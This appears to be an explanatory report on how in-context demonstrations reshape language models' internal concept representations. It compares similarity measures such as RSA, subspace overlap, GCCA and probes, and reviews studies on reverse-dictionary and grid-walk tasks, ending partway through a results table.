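# How In-Context Demonstrations Change a Language Model's Representations of Concepts, and When the Change Levels Off

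## What demonstrations are and where a model represents a concept

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It does so with billions of numbers, the weights, which training sets and which normally stay fixed afterwards. A user can still get such a model to carry out a new task, with no further training, by putting worked examples into the text it receives, the prompt. A short prompt of this kind looks as follows:

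```
dried grape ⇒ raisin
a small guitar having four strings ⇒ ukulele
Earth's natural satellite ⇒
```

The two complete lines are demonstrations, worked examples that come before the question. The unfinished line is the query, the new item the model has to answer. A capable model continues with "moon", although the prompt contains no instruction to name things from their descriptions. This is called in-context learning, which means that a model improves on a task by using what is in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

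*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term together with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. The paper also sorted prompts by their number of "shots", or demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations, and a few-shot prompt contains several. The few-shot prompts in the paper typically had between 10 and 100, the most that fit in GPT-3's input. On most tasks, more demonstrations led to better answers. Later researchers found that the gains often become small after a modest number, and that the model's internal activations for the concepts involved also change as demonstrations accumulate. It is harder to determine how much of the improvement this internal change explains, and the answer depends on what is measured inside the model.

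### From the prompt to the prediction

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built prompts like the one above from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday object concepts with short definitions. A model processes such a prompt in the standard way, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full.

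The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols such as the arrow. A lookup table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. Llama-3.1 70B, the largest model that Xu and colleagues tested, has 80 layers above the lookup table and hidden states of 8,192 numbers. Qwen2.5 3B, which has the smallest hidden states of the models they tested, has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers.

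Within a layer, the hidden state changes according to

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{\ell,k} + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,k}$ is the output of the $k$-th of $K$ attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention heads move information between positions. For position $i$, a head compares the vector there with the vectors at $i$ and at every earlier position, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then sums the vectors in proportion to those weights, after passing them through a learned matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state at $i$. Later positions never enter the sum. From this design *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) derives that the running hidden states are the only channel between components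 in different layers and positions. If "raisin" in the example has any effect on the answer to the query, some attention head has carried it forward.

The model makes its prediction at the last position, the arrow after "satellite". It multiplies the final hidden state there by a matrix to get a score for each item in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

In this architecture, information can take many routes from the demonstrations to that last arrow. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) identified the routes that a small model, Gemma-2 2B, depends on in five simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a verb's past tense. They cut the connection between two positions by replacing what one would receive from the other with values from a prompt full of random words. They first kept only the routes from each example's input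 to its output, and from the outputs and the query to the final separator. The model retained at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitals and on capitalising words. Restoring connections between one example and the next brought performance with ten demonstrations back to at least 90% of normal on all five tasks. The model links examples to one another mostly in the lower half of its layers, and gathers information at the final separator mostly in the middle and upper layers. The hidden states over a late demonstration therefore already carry information from earlier ones, so the demonstrations do not contribute independently.

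Xu and colleagues found a similar order in Llama-3.1 70B. They identified the attention heads that mattered when they corrupted the demonstrations. Up to about layer 38, these heads attended mostly to the demonstrations. Beyond roughly layer 40, their attention shifted to the query and the final arrow.

The same query therefore has different hidden states under different prompts. The arrow after "satellite" starts from the same vector whatever comes before it, but the attention heads then sum over earlier positions, so replacing the raisin line with another pair changes the sum and the hidden states in every later layer. The hidden states over the demonstrations cannot depend on the query, because the query comes after them, and the model can fit the demonstrations to the question only at the query's own positions. Since almost any change to the preceding text will move the query's hidden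 states a little, such movement alone is weak evidence about concepts.

### Which vector stands for a concept

Researchers choose a hidden state, or an average of several, to represent a concept such as MOON, because no part of the model is labelled as that concept. In this report, "concept representation" means the chosen hidden state or average. Studies differ in which hidden states they choose and whether they average them.

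When the prompt describes the concept, researchers usually take the hidden state at the final arrow as its representation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, write it as $h_c = \text{encode}(\text{description} \mid \text{context})$ and take the vector from the second-to-last layer. They use descriptions because single words can be ambiguous ("bat"), while quite different descriptions can pick out the same thing. The vertical bar means that the representation is specific to a description in a given context. To obtain representations for a set of concepts, they keep the demonstrations fixed and run the model once for each query description. Because the second-to-last layer is so close to the output, it is hard to tell whether the vector there reflects the concept of the moon or the word "moon" that is about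 to appear. The 2026 paper follows the same position through all the layers, mainly to find out where the structure first emerges.

When the word itself occurs many times in the prompt, researchers instead average the hidden states across its occurrences. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) take the mean of one layer's hidden states at every occurrence of a word such as "apple" in the preceding 50 tokens. Averaging evens out the peculiarities of single occurrences, but it also blurs any change within the window. The average also captures something different from the state at an arrow, because the model has just received the word and is not about to produce it.

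On some philosophical accounts, a direction in a model's hidden states represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and also plays a causal role in the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on such accounts to discuss a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge, both in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest activations occur only for the bridge. It also meets the causal requirement, since the model described itself as the bridge when researchers forced the activation to ten times its usual maximum. A hidden state at an arrow or an average over occurrences is a measurement, and its causal role has to be tested separately.

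### What the context supplies, and in what amounts

Demonstrations in a prompt can indicate which task the user wants. After "Austria ⇒ Vienna" and "China ⇒ Beijing", the correct response to "Germany" is its capital, whereas other demonstrations would have called for a language or a continent. This task information can be quite independent of the particular words in the examples. Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the final separator received from the examples with activations from other examples. Performance held up when the new examples were of the same task, but largely collapsed when their pairs didn't have the right relation.

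A prompt can also identify which known concept the user means. The moon appeared many times in the model's training data, so the description only has to identify it. In the opening example, the demonstrations set the task and the query description identifies the concept. These two roles are not fully separable, because the demonstrations also affect the hidden state that represents the description's meaning.

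Giving a known word a new meaning is a different case. Park and colleagues place unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, and feed the model a long sequence that moves from each word to one of its neighbours. In that prompt "apple" may be next to "sand", a relation that doesn't follow from the words' usual meanings. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether in-context learning means learning a task afresh or recognising one from training. A model could handle definitions and capitals mostly by recognising the task. With a random grid, it may well recognise that the sequence is a walk, but it has to get the neighbours from the prompt.

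These designs also vary different quantities. The two papers by Xu and colleagues vary the number of demonstrations, from 1 to 48 in one and up to 120 in the other. Each demonstration is a separate pair with its own answer. Park and colleagues vary the length of one running sequence, in which every word is both evidence and something to predict, so there are no separate demonstrations to count. A result at 24 demonstrations therefore cannot be matched to a result at 24 words of a walk, and the two kinds of curve cannot be plotted on the same axis.

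Papers differ in what they count as an example. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, present a sequence over a hidden grid or line and then, in most settings, ten word pairs that illustrate a rule such as "two steps down". Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, use the same task, but each of their demonstrations includes a walk of 48 to 80 steps, the word pairs that illustrate the rule, and a solved question. They give the model up to 32 such demonstrations and keep the final query fixed. They count a prompt in the style of Lepori and colleagues as zero-shot, even though it contains word pairs.

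### Three senses of levelling off

A measure levels off when additional demonstrations barely change it. This report covers three kinds of measure, which don't necessarily level off after the same number of demonstrations.

- **Accuracy** is the share of queries that the model answers correctly.
- **Geometry** is the arrangement of the concept representations, for instance which of them lie close together.
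- **Use** is how far the model's answers depend on those representations. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the response, and "inert" if one can decode it from the hidden states but the response does not depend on it.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how demonstrations can change a model's answer without changing the distance between its representations of two concepts. Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates. A description of the moon produces $(1, s)$ and a description of a star produces $(-1, s)$, where $s$ grows with the number of demonstrations. Later layers multiply the first coordinate by a factor that increases with $s$, and the product is the score for the word "moon". A rival word, perhaps one copied from the last demonstration, always scores 0.5. The query describes the moon.

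| Demonstrations | Distance between moon and star | Score for "moon" | Answer | Score lost if the first coordinate is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.6 | right | 0.6 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.9 |

The distance between the two concepts never changes, so by that measure the geometry is level from the start. Accuracy improves between one and eight demonstrations and then levels off, because it depends only on which word the model ranks highest. Use is still increasing at thirty-two demonstrations. Conversely, demonstrations might keep rearranging the concepts without changing accuracy, as long as every correct word still ranks highest.

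Matsutani and colleagues found something close to the toy case in real models. As the number of demonstrations rose from 0 to 32, the grid stayed about as easy to recover from the hidden states, and neighbouring words stayed about as close together. Accuracy rose, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Compared with deleting an unrelated part of the hidden state, deleting the grid information harmed the answers more when the prompt contained demonstrations than when it had none.

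Their results also show why a claim that the geometry has levelled off should name the measure used. The pattern of distances among the words hardly changed, but the words moved together to a different region of the hidden-state space, much as $s$ shifts both points in the toy model without changing the distance between them. Two measures can also give different results in the definition task, where the similarities among concepts change little after 24 demonstrations but their agreement with human similarity judgements improves until about 48.

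## How representations formed under different contexts are compared

Suppose a model processes the same four queries twice, once after each of two different sets of demonstrations. The hidden states at a chosen layer form two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per concept and one column per coordinate. Any claim that the geometry changes, or that the change levels off, depends on the method used to compare $X$ with $Y$. Methods can disagree completely even in simple cases, because some compare only the relations among the concepts, while others also compare the concepts' positions in hidden-state space.

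To illustrate the difference, suppose hidden states have four coordinates and the four concepts form a square. The square lies in the plane of the first two coordinates after the first set of demonstrations, and in the plane of the last two after the second set.

| Concept | First context | Second context |
|---|---|---|
| moon | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| star | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
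| raisin | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, −1) |
| plum | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 1) |

Every direction in the first plane is perpendicular to every direction in the second. This is possible only in four or more dimensions, because in three-dimensional space two planes through the same point always share a line, as a wall and a floor do.

### Comparing tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare a brain with a computer model, or one brain with another. There is no obvious way to match the neurons of one system with the units of another. *Representational geometry*, a review of the method, explains that RSA avoids this problem by comparing the distances between activity patterns in one system with the corresponding distances in the other.

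For $m$ concepts, the analyst computes the similarity of every pair in the first context, which gives a table $M_X$, and does the same in the second context to get $M_Y$. Each table is symmetric, so only the entries above the diagonal count. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of entries:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho\big(\text{upper}(M_X),\ \text{upper}(M_Y)\big), \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

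Here $n = m(m-1)/2$ is the number of pairs and $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $k$. (This short form of $\rho$ holds when there are no ties.) Four concepts give six pairs:

| Pair | Similarity, first context | Rank | Similarity, second context | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon–star | 0.80 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| raisin–plum | 0.70 | 2 | 0.78 | 1 |
| moon–plum | 0.45 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 |
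| star–plum | 0.40 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| moon–raisin | 0.35 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |
| star–raisin | 0.30 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 |

Two adjacent ranks have changed places, so $\sum d_k^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.943$. The last four similarities all fell substantially, but this does not affect $\rho$ because their order is the same. With the 1,854 concepts of THINGS there would be 1,717,731 pairs, and a single such swap would not visibly change $\rho$.

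In the two-planes example, the sides of the square have length 2 and the diagonals have length 2.83 in both contexts. The RSA score for these distances is therefore exactly 1, even though every concept is far from its old position.

RSA does not prescribe a similarity function, and the choice matters. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) both survive a rotation of the whole space. Rank correlation across coordinates need not. This function ranks the numbers within each of the two hidden states and correlates the ranks, so it depends on which axes the numbers refer to. If the first square turns by 45 degrees within its own plane, moon moves to $(\sqrt2, 0, 0, 0)$ and star to $(0, -\sqrt2, 0, 0)$. The cosine between them stays at 0, but their rank correlation rises from 0 to 1/3. For moon and plum it falls to −1/3. RSA between the square and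 its turned copy then drops to 0.87, even though the relations are the same. (The move to the perpendicular plane happens to leave rank correlation unchanged, because it only relabels coordinates.)

In their 2025 study of concepts inferred from definitions, Xu and colleagues measured similarity mainly by rank correlation across coordinates. They considered cosine too sensitive to outliers, and rank correlation agreed better with two sets of human ratings. They repeated the analysis with cosine as a check. Because rank correlation depends on the order of the coordinate values, their main score can fall below 1 even when the relations between concepts have not changed, which makes it a somewhat stricter test than RSA on distances.

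Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so it changes if all the concept representations shift together, whereas Euclidean distances do not. Demonstrations cause such shifts, so the analyst should subtract the average hidden state before using cosine similarity.

### Comparing directions

RSA does not match individual coordinates, because a brain and a model have no coordinates in common. In two runs of the same model, however, the hundredth number in a hidden state is the same coordinate whatever the prompt, so researchers can also test whether the model keeps the concepts in the same directions. This matters because later layers apply the same weights in every context. A layer whose weights use only the first two coordinates will get no information about the square once it has moved to the other two.

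**Subspace overlap** compares the directions that two sets of representations occupy. Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto the first subspace, $\Pi'$ the matrix that projects onto the second, and $r$ the number of dimensions in each. Then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Pi\,\Pi')}{r} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other; the second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. A wall and a floor have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, so their overlap is 0.5. The two planes of the example have two angles of 90 degrees and an overlap of 0.

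Matsutani and colleagues use the trace formula in their grid experiments, and Xu and colleagues use the angle formula in the 2026 paper. The two formulas give the same value for subspaces of equal dimension. Matsutani and colleagues also report a normalised distance between subspaces, $\lVert \Pi - \Pi' \rVert_F / \sqrt{2r}$. Expanding the square shows that this distance equals $\sqrt{1 - \text{overlap}}$, so it adds no information beyond the overlap.

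Overlap doesn't measure how the concepts are arranged inside the subspace. If moon and star swapped positions in the first plane, the overlap would still be 1, while RSA would fall to −0.5. The same overlap score can also mean very different things in different models, because the score expected by chance varies. Two random subspaces of $r$ dimensions in a space of $d$ dimensions overlap by $r/d$ on average. For a plane in the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B, that is less than 0.001, so unrelated planes would score near zero. Xu and colleagues found subspaces of about 1,180 dimensions in Llama-3.1 70B, where chance is 0.14, and about 1,537 dimensions out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B, where chance is 0.75.

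Matsutani and colleagues found that the average shift caused by demonstrations makes an angle close to 90 degrees with a given plane. A random direction in 2,560 dimensions makes an angle of about 88 degrees with any given plane, so the finding rules out a shift mainly within the plane but shows nothing more specific by itself. They acknowledge this and also use other measures.

**Generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA)** is a way of finding a subspace that several sets of hidden states share. Xu and colleagues apply it to layers. For each layer $\ell$, with hidden states $X_\ell$, it chooses a linear map $W_\ell$ so that all the mapped versions come as close as possible to one common table $G$:

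$$\min_{G,\{W_\ell\}} \sum_{\ell} \lVert G - X_\ell W_\ell \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } G^\top G = I$$

Each column of $G$ is a pattern across concepts, such as "positive for moon and star, negative for raisin and plum", that a linear map can produce from every layer. If we apply GCCA to the two planes instead of two layers, it finds a perfect match, because one map can pick out the first two coordinates and the other map the last two. It would still find a perfect match if the second square were stretched into a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide, which lowers distance-based RSA to 0.87. GCCA is therefore even more permissive than RSA about what counts as the same structure.

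When hidden states have more coordinates than there are concepts, as in Llama-3.1 70B, some linear map will take almost any set of hidden states to almost any target. To limit this risk, Xu and colleagues add a small penalty on large weights and use a permutation test to decide how many dimensions to keep. They shuffle the concepts separately in each layer, 500 times, and keep only components stronger than 95% of their shuffled counterparts. High agreement between layers after GCCA is still weak evidence, because the method is designed to find it. Comparing subspaces derived separately from different prompts is more informative, and Xu and colleagues do this by measuring the subspaces' overlap and applying RSA within them. They note that their procedure favours linear, high-variance structure that is consistent across layers, so it may miss information without these properties.

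**The parallelism score** compares the step from one concept to another. For concepts $a$ and $b$ in contexts $c$ and $c'$ it is

$$\text{PS}_{ab} = \cos\big(h_a^{c} - h_b^{c},\ h_a^{c'} - h_b^{c'}\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. In the two-planes example the step from star to moon is $(0, 2, 0, 0)$ in the first context and $(0, 0, 0, 2)$ in the second. These are perpendicular, as are the steps for the other five pairs, so the score is 0. A shift that moves every concept by the same amount cancels in the subtraction and leaves the score at 1. The score uses only the direction of each step, so a pair that moves twice as far apart along the same line also keeps a perfect score. The 2025 study by Xu and colleagues used it alongside RSA.

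**A linear probe** can be trained with one number of demonstrations and tested with another. The probe of Matsutani and colleagues estimates whether two words are neighbours on the hidden grid. It maps each hidden state to a few coordinates with a matrix $W$ and computes

$$p_{uv} = \sigma\big(\beta - \lVert W^\top h_u - W^\top h_v \rVert^2\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a learned threshold and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. They score the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random pair of neighbours a higher probability than a random pair of non-neighbours, so guessing scores 0.5.

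In this example, the sides of the square join neighbours and the diagonals join non-neighbours. A probe trained in the first context uses the first two coordinates, where the squared distance is 4 along a side and 8 along a diagonal. With $\beta = 6$, it gives sides a probability of 0.88 and diagonals 0.12. In the second context, those two coordinates are zero for every concept, so the probe gives all six pairs a probability of 0.998 and its AUROC falls to 0.5. A new probe trained in the second context would separate the pairs perfectly, so no information has been lost.

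This probe uses only differences between hidden states, so a shift common to all the words cannot affect it. Matsutani and colleagues found that a probe trained with one number of demonstrations worked less well with another the further apart the two numbers were, so some of the directions that carry the grid must have changed as well. It is harder to say how far they changed, because if a model holds the same information in several places, two probes may rely on different ones even when little has changed. Matsutani and colleagues expected such duplication. They removed grid information repeatedly, retraining the probe each time, because one removal could leave some behind. Training two probes on separate samples with the same number of demonstrations would show how much disagreement to expect from duplication alone.

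### Comparing representations with a known graph

In the grid experiments the researchers know which words should be close together, so they can score each context against the correct answer. **Dirichlet energy** adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E(H) = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours in the graph and 0 otherwise. The sum counts each edge twice, so the square, with four sides of squared length 4, has an energy of 32.

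The energy would reach its minimum, zero, if every word had the same vector, but the representation would then contain nothing about the graph. Shrinking the square to a tenth of its size also lowers the energy, to 0.32, without changing how the words are arranged relative to one another. The energy could therefore fall simply because the hidden states have become more alike. Park and colleagues saw distinct positions for the words in their plots and high accuracy on the task, neither of which would be possible if all the vectors were the same. They also repeated the analysis after centring the representations and dividing them by their variance, and got similar but noisier results.

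The plots show the two directions of greatest variation around the mean (the first two principal components). The lowest-energy way to give each word a single number is to give every word the same number, but this solution has no variation around the mean and so cannot appear in the plots. The next two solutions, each required to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, produce good drawings of rings and grids when used as horizontal and vertical coordinates. Park and colleagues prove that if a representation minimises the energy without degenerating, its first two principal components are these two solutions.

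Lepori et al. and Matsutani et al. divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs, neighbours or not. This normalised energy doesn't change when the whole arrangement shrinks. For the square it is 32/64 = 0.5, compared with an average of 0.67 when the words are assigned to the corners at random. For a 4-by-4 grid, the random level is 0.20 and the lowest possible value is about 0.04. The measure never reaches zero for a connected graph.

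Even normalised energy can stay the same when a representation loses part of the grid's structure. If the square collapses onto a line, with moon and star together at one end and raisin and plum at the other, its normalised energy is still 0.5. The same happens in a larger grid when a representation separates the columns but not the rows.

**Distance correlation**, which Lepori and colleagues also report, detects the collapse. It correlates the Euclidean distance between two words' representations with the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them on the grid. The intact square scores 1 and the collapsed one scores 0.5. A perfect 4-by-4 grid scores 0.96, because straight-line diagonals are shorter than the route along the edges, so 1 isn't the right target for larger grids.

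Both measures give the same values in the two planes, since they depend only on distances within a context.

### Same relations and same location

The next table shows all the measures for three changes to the first square. In the second column the square moves to the perpendicular plane, in the third it slides three units along the first coordinate, and in the fourth moon and star swap corners.

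| Measure | Perpendicular plane | Slide | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| RSA, cosine without centring | 1 | 0.43 | −0.5 |
| Subspace overlap | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GCCA, axes that match | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Parallelism score | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| AUROC of the original probe | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Normalised Dirichlet energy (originally 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
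| Distance correlation with the original square | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

"Stable" therefore has at least two meanings. Representations can keep the *same relations* to one another, which RSA on distances and the two graph measures test, or the *same location*, which involves both the directions they occupy and their average position. Overlap and probe transfer test the directions, and the distance between the two averages tests the position. The parallelism score requires both the relations and the directions to persist, at least approximately. In the definition task of Xu and colleagues, it rises along with RSA, so both settle. The grid task separates the two, as noted earlier.

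Levelling off in geometry is ambiguous in the same way, and the curves can mislead even when the measure is clear. RSA scores cannot exceed 1, so some flattening is unavoidable as they approach that limit. A score of 0.97 can rise by at most 0.03, however many demonstrations are added. The spacing between tested settings also affects the shape of a curve. Matsutani and colleagues test 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations and find that the distance between subspaces at consecutive settings shrinks as demonstrations are added. The first comparison spans one demonstration and the last spans sixteen, so the change per demonstration shrinks even faster than the distance does.

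### Why identical queries raise the score

Researchers normally use the same queries when they compare two contexts, so the hidden state at the final arrow depends on the same description in both runs. Descriptions that share words, or that the model already represents similarly, will tend to have similar hidden states after any prompt. The similarity tables for the two contexts would therefore correlate even if the demonstrations had no effect.

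*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that similar inputs tend to have similar representations in the first few layers, so even random networks that behave quite differently can get high similarity scores. The paper corrects for this by removing the part of each table of representation similarities that the similarities among the inputs predict. When the inputs are definitions, this could remove too much, because their meaning is also what the researchers want to study.

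A high RSA between a prompt with one demonstration and a prompt with 120 is weak evidence that demonstrations build a common structure, because the prompts share the same queries, and this alone could raise the RSA. The increase in RSA as demonstrations accumulate is better evidence, because the queries stay the same throughout. Part of the increase could still come from the model adapting to the prompt's format. Testing prompts of the same length and format but with mismatched descriptions and words would help separate the two effects.

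In the grid experiments, Matsutani and colleagues also measure the words within the fixed query's random walk. That walk alone contains enough information to lay out the grid, so the small change in the relations is not surprising.

### Published criticism and the controls that answer it

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) give the most direct criticism of RSA in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They construct two systems that transform their inputs by very different functions, one based on the distance between inputs and the other on the angle between them. The two systems get a high RSA score on a set of birds and bicycles, where distances and angles in the input happen to agree (a "mimic effect"), but a low score on dogs and aeroplanes, where distances and angles disagree (a "modulation effect").

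The first effect is less worrying when both sets of representations come from one model with fixed weights, but the second still applies fully. An RSA score for everyday objects depends on the objects as well as the model. Dujmović and colleagues argue that the hierarchical categories in common datasets make misleadingly high scores likely. THINGS has such categories. If animals stay separate from food in every context, that alone will keep many pairs in roughly the same order of similarity, even if the arrangement within each category changes.

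RSA can also depend mostly on features that have little to do with the task. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained to output two features. Two networks that computed the same complex function of different inputs looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple features, because the simple features accounted for more of the variance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two networks with the same feature directions can have arbitrarily different similarity tables if they repeat those directions a different number of times. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that, in deep linear networks, RSA reliably reflects what a network computes only when some constraint forces a unique similarity table. An RSA curve may therefore flatten because the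 high-variance part of the hidden state has stopped changing, even while demonstrations continue to change a smaller component that affects the answer.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two similarity tables, but uses their values instead of their ranks. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the usual form of CKA can reach its maximum on independent random data, depending on the ratio of samples to features. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA's chance level grows with the width of the representations relative to the number of samples. They also show that reporting the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the score, and more so in deeper models.

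Their correction is to shuffle which item in one set corresponds to which item in the other, recompute the score many times, and take a high percentile $\tau$ of the results as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\text{max}} - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

If the analyst searched over layers, the shuffled runs must include the same search. After this correction, an apparent trend for larger language and vision models to be more similar globally largely disappeared, although they still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Width is less of a problem for RSA as defined above, because its average over all shuffles is exactly zero, than for subspace overlap, particularly when comparing small and large models. Shuffling also assumes that the items are interchangeable. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped items need restricted shuffles that keep the groups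 intact, and this applies to objects that fall into categories. Nor does shuffling correct for similarity caused by identical queries, because it breaks the link between each query and itself and so removes that similarity from the baseline.

The studies of demonstrations use several other controls:

- **Fresh demonstrations.** Xu and colleagues repeat each condition five times with new random demonstrations, which separates the effect of their number from the effect of a lucky selection.
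- **Random subspaces.** Both Xu and colleagues and Matsutani and colleagues compare interventions on the subspace they found with interventions on random ones of the same size. This tests whether the particular directions matter or whether any disturbance of that kind would do the same.
- **Random features.** Matsutani and colleagues replace the hidden states with random noise and train the probe again. It scores about 0.5, so the probe isn't powerful enough to produce the grid from nothing.
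- **Several measures.** In the 2025 study, RSA with rank correlation, RSA with cosine and the parallelism score all level off after about the same number of demonstrations, so the result does not depend on one similarity function.

Agreement among these three measures is less reassuring because they share a weakness: all of them use the same hidden states for the same queries. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of similarity index. It also notes that no external standard exists for a good similarity score, which leaves only internal controls. Studies of demonstrations can partly address this problem, because researchers can alter the representations and check whether the model's answers change.

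## Familiar concepts inferred from definitions

Xu and colleagues (2025) applied RSA and the parallelism score to the definition task, also known as the reverse-dictionary task. As they added demonstrations, they tracked the model's accuracy, the relations among its concept representations, and how well those relations agreed with human judgements.

For all five runs at each number of demonstrations, Xu and colleagues drew the demonstrations from a random fifth of the objects in THINGS, about 370, and used the rest as queries. The model always chose the most probable next token, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the object's name or a synonym listed in THINGS. They tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. Most of the results come from Meta's LLaMA3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, but parts of the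 study cover 66 other models.

### The main curves

LLaMA3-70B named 79.51% of the objects correctly with one demonstration and 89.45% with 24, cutting its errors almost in half. Further demonstrations brought only marginal gains. Some of the remaining errors may not be real mistakes, because a good answer counts as wrong if it is missing from the list of synonyms. More demonstrations would correct few errors of that kind.

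Xu and colleagues tracked the geometry by measuring how well the concept representations after fewer demonstrations agreed with those after 120. The table shows the results for each of their three measures.

| Agreement with the 120-demonstration representations | 1 demonstration | 24 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, rank correlation | 0.800 | 0.970 |
| RSA, cosine | 0.759 | 0.962 |
| Parallelism score | 0.840 | 0.974 |

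Beyond 24 demonstrations all three measures changed little. On this task, then, accuracy and geometry level off at about the same point.

That point is only approximate, since "marginal" has no numerical definition here. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already run the task on 15 older models with at most 13 billion weights. Average accuracy improved notably with three demonstrations and levelled off somewhere between 12 and 24. In 2026 Xu and colleagues repeated the measurement with Llama-3.1 70B, whose accuracy rose from 74.56% with one demonstration to 87.95% with 24 and then hardly changed. The variation between runs shrank from 4.69 percentage points to 0.32, so the choice of demonstrations mattered much less with 24 than with one. (For LLaMA3-70B, the variation was 0.30 points in both cases.) Agreement between contexts also rose up to 24 demonstrations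 and then rose more slowly. Largely the same team carried out all three studies on the same database, so they are replications across models more than independent confirmations.

In the 2025 study, accuracy and agreement with the reference had a rank correlation of 0.976 across the different numbers of demonstrations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.730 to 1.000. The other two measures gave the same 0.976. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's ability to infer concepts reflects the relational structure. However, any two quantities that both rise with the number of demonstrations will have a rank correlation close to 1, even if they are otherwise unrelated. The correlation also seems to be based on few points. Eight points with one pair of neighbouring ranks swapped would give $1 - 12/504 = 0.976$, and ten points with two such swaps would give the same value after rounding.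 A better test would hold the number of demonstrations fixed and check whether runs with better-aligned representations were also more accurate, though with 24 demonstrations the runs may differ too little for that.

### What correct pairs add

The 2024 study helps separate the effect of correct pairs from that of the prompt's format. Xu and colleagues tested prompts with 24 correct pairs and prompts with 24 mismatched pairs, in which each description came with an unrelated word. They also tested a prompt with no demonstrations, which gave the description followed by "can be called as".

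They measured accuracy. As a rough check on the geometry, they also measured how well the concept representations fell into 18 human-labelled categories, such as animal, food and tool. They left out one object at a time, averaged the representations of the remaining objects in each category, and assigned the left-out object to the category with the nearest average. The table gives the percentages for five of the 15 models.

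| Model | Accuracy, correct pairs | Accuracy, mismatched pairs | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Categories, correct pairs | Categories, mismatched pairs | Categories, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 78.3 | 0.1 | 57.2 | 90.4 | 57.6 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6 | 1.8 | 58.0 | 91.5 | 45.0 | 87.4 |
| MPT-7B | 70.9 | 0.1 | 50.5 | 90.3 | 61.1 | 89.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | 70.9 | 4.4 | 47.3 | 90.6 | 63.8 | 54.0 |
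| Pythia 6.9B | 60.1 | 47.0 | 30.6 | 90.7 | 89.5 | 83.2 |

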